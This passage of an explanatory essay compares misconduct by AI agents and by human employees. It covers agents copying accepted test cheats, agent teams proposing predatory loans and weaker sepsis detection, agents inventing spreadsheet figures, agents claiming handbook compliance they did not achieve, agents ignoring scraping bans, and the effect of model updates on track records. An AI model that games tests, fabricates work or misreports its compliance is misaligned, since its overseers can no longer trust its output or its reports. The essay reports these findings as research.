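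Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the work of six neighbors, without labels. Where honest agents stayed silent, 30 percent of agents were cheating within a few rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

None of these agents cheated on the next problem, so they seem to have learned a trick for one problem rather than a general habit. In a smaller experiment, cheating did carry over. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. But when fresh agents took over with only the earlier agents' notes, 39 percent cheated. A company can restart its agents this way, whereas an employee who has learned a bad habit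 takes it to the next task.

Honest agents could stop much of the spread if they spoke up early. When agents could see one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning from an honest teammate cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Most of these results come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The other OpenAI models Vaid tested also copied accepted cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did and reported the faulty test all 84 times. That result may not hold for other Anthropic models, because Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

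### Misconduct that spreads between colleagues

Showing that people copy each other's misconduct is harder, because dishonest people may choose the same employer, and colleagues share the same temptations. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, got around this by studying mergers between US financial advisory firms. Suppose firms A and B both have branches in Boston and Chicago, and the only advisers with a history of fraud are in A's Boston branch. After the merger, B's Boston advisers work with them, while B's Chicago advisers join colleagues without one. If fraud then rises more among B's Boston advisers than among its Chicago advisers, neither B's general policies nor the advisers' choice of employer can easily explain the difference.

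Dimmock and Gerken (2018) found in *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* that advisers who met a new coworker with a history of misconduct became 37 percent more likely to commit misconduct. On average, each case led to another 0.59 cases through coworkers. The absolute increase is small. About 1.1 percent of advisers in the earlier version of the study committed fraud over three years, and raising that rate by 37 percent would add about four offenders per 1,000.

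Police records from London show a similar pattern. PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion* reports that when the share of an officer's peers with a history of misconduct rose by 10 percent, the officer's own chance of misconduct over the next three months rose by nearly 8 percent. Misconduct fell when the share of such peers fell. Brief contact may matter less, since Dallas officers who answered emergency calls alongside colleagues with disciplinary records were no more likely to get into trouble themselves.

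The two situations have little in common, so the agents' jump from 4 to 94 percent is hard to compare with the advisers' 37 percent increase. Vaid's agents saw a ready-made solution to their current problem, often with apparent approval. The advisers met someone with a bad record, who may have kept the details private, and the researchers counted only offenses that led to complaints. Office workers might copy a colleague's shortcut nearly as often as the agents did if they saw "accepted" written next to it, but testing this would require giving people Vaid's task.

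Dimmock and colleagues also found stronger effects between advisers of similar age or the same ethnicity. Copies of one model are more alike than any two advisers, and a shared record can expose all the others to one agent's method at once. Misconduct could therefore spread much faster among agents than among staff, even if each agent were no easier to corrupt than a person.

### When nobody takes charge

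A team can also behave badly even if no member copies a cheat. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams met the business goals better than the single agents did but followed Anthropic's ethical guidelines less closely. People who rated a sample of the proposals without knowing their source also found the teams' work less ethical.

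In one task, a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. In their summary of the study, Shen and colleagues write that a single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, calling it predatory lending, and proposed financial health programs instead. A team of agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web, often didn't consider the ethics of the whole plan. Some ignored emails from agents that raised concerns, then stopped including those agents.

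In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such failures. In one task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was required to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep costs low, but it could not do both, so the agents had to choose. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of nine agents wrote the software than when a single agent did. In a test set with 28 sepsis patients, the team's software missed about 17 more of them.

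Across the five models in the study, single agents scored about 24 points higher on safety than teams. The study tested whether this was due to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it. An AI model read the agents' records and noted whether any agent had tested the finished system, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. After allowing for these three behaviors, the difference fell to about 4 points. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviors explained much less of the gap.

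Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification plus a designated safety lead, an agent with authority to change any part of the system. Because the researchers assigned this arrangement themselves, its success is stronger evidence for their explanation than the records alone. Human organizations have the same weakness, and the study draws on research into the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster and into bystanders at emergencies. It does not measure whether agents are worse than people.

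Some of these agents were doing the part they had been given, and none were stealing or plotting. An employer that tested each agent alone could still approve a team whose behavior it had never tested. Hiring tests have a similar limit, since they assess applicants one at a time and are of little use in predicting how a department will behave.

### People and agents given the same work

Very few studies compare the honesty of people and agents on the same task. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 human workers with four agent systems on 16 tasks, such as analyzing data and designing web pages. The agents were much faster and cheaper, but their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower.

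Some agents hid their failures. One could not read the numbers in scanned bills, so it put plausible, invented figures in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Another had trouble reading the company reports the user supplied and switched to versions it found online. These examples show that agents fabricate work, but not how much more often they do so than people. The comparison also favored the humans in one respect, because the researchers hired freelancers with good ratings from earlier clients, who had passed a kind of screening and had reputations to protect. The agents were 2025 systems, so their success rates are a poor guide to those of current ones.

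*ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) comes closest to comparing rule-breaking by AI agents and people. The researchers told six AI agents to scrape websites (collect their content automatically) and gave similar tasks to 180 people. Of the 1,895 sites in the study, 1,626 prohibited scraping in their terms of service or in a file listing what automated visitors may access. Given a plain instruction, most agents obeyed the prohibition less than 5 percent of the time, while people obeyed it about 49 percent of the time.

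Even so, Imperial and colleagues describe people's compliance as comparable to the agents', perhaps because the agents did much better when the prompt included the site's rules. With the full text and a strong legal warning, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each complied about 86 percent of the time.

People were also much more likely than agents to refuse when scraping was allowed. Someone who refused half of all requests without reading any rules would still obey scraping bans 50 percent of the time, so general reluctance may explain part of the human advantage. Claude showed a similar pattern when the prompt told it to ignore the rules, refusing 99.7 percent of the time on sites that banned scraping and 98.5 percent on sites that did not. An employer would want to know both rates before calling a person or an agent law-abiding. The task also involved breaking a third party's rules at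 the user's request, which is different from cheating an employer.

A test of whether agents follow company rules would be more relevant, and *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) provides one. Each of its 65 tasks places an agent in an invented company with email, files and a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement in 36.2 percent of trials. Agents followed requests from people who lacked the authority to make them, carried out required checks and then ignored the results, and said they had complied when they had not.

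That poor score does not show that models do worse than employees, because the benchmark only compares models with each other. The grading is also strict. The average task has 12.7 requirements, and a worker who met each one 92 percent of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about 35 percent of tasks without a mistake. Many conscientious employees might do no better with an unfamiliar 100-page handbook, though they might be more likely to admit that they had skipped something. Giving the same tasks to office workers would show whether that is true.

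No published study seems to have given people the scenarios that developers use to test models for blackmail or sabotage, so nobody knows whether an employee with the same emails, access and threat of replacement would behave better. Volunteers would know they were playing a part and had no job to lose, but critics make a similar complaint about the model tests. Even an imperfect human result would help show how much of the misconduct comes from the model and how much from the scenario.

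### What an update does to a track record

People usually change slowly, as the Dunedin results on self-control suggest. A developer can replace a model overnight, which changes every agent running on it at once, so their track record may no longer apply. A call center's track record also becomes outdated as staff leave, but more gradually, because only a few leave at a time.

The studies of AI teams show that one version's record may be a poor guide to how the next will behave. When Shen and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the ethical gap between teams and single agents on the consulting tasks fell from .48 to .05 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the sepsis task it fell from .15 to .01. But on the news task, teams and single agents improved by about the same amount, so the gap between them did not change. An employer that saw only the consulting results might have thought the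 update had solved the problem.

Later versions did not continue the improvement. In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, the sepsis detection rate was about 35 percentage points lower for teams running on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 than for single agents. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on that task and the smallest on the news task, at 3 points. Some of the difference from the earlier study probably comes from how the researchers organized the teams, since even Opus 4.1 had a smaller sepsis gap in the later study. If so, an employer that reorganizes a team of agents could make the team's record out of date even without changing the model.

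A small change to the instructions could also affect how often agents cheat. In one of Vaid's experiments, 4 of 68 agents working with an empty record cheated. When single agents instead received a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. The sentence did not permit cheating, and a manager might have added it to be helpful.

An old record still helps predict common misconduct, as OpenAI's data showed, though it can miss sudden changes. It is even less reliable for predicting rare and serious failures. If each new version has an independent 1 percent chance of a dangerous flaw and a company installs four versions a year, there is about an 18 percent chance that at least one of the 20 versions installed over five years has such a flaw. Even if the first 19 are safe, the twentieth still has a 1 percent chance of a dangerous flaw.

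A company can limit the damage from a flawed new version by giving it a small share of the work first and keeping the old version available. This trial should reveal flaws that appear in everyday tasks, but a flaw that appears only in unusual circumstances could go undetected and then be present in every copy.
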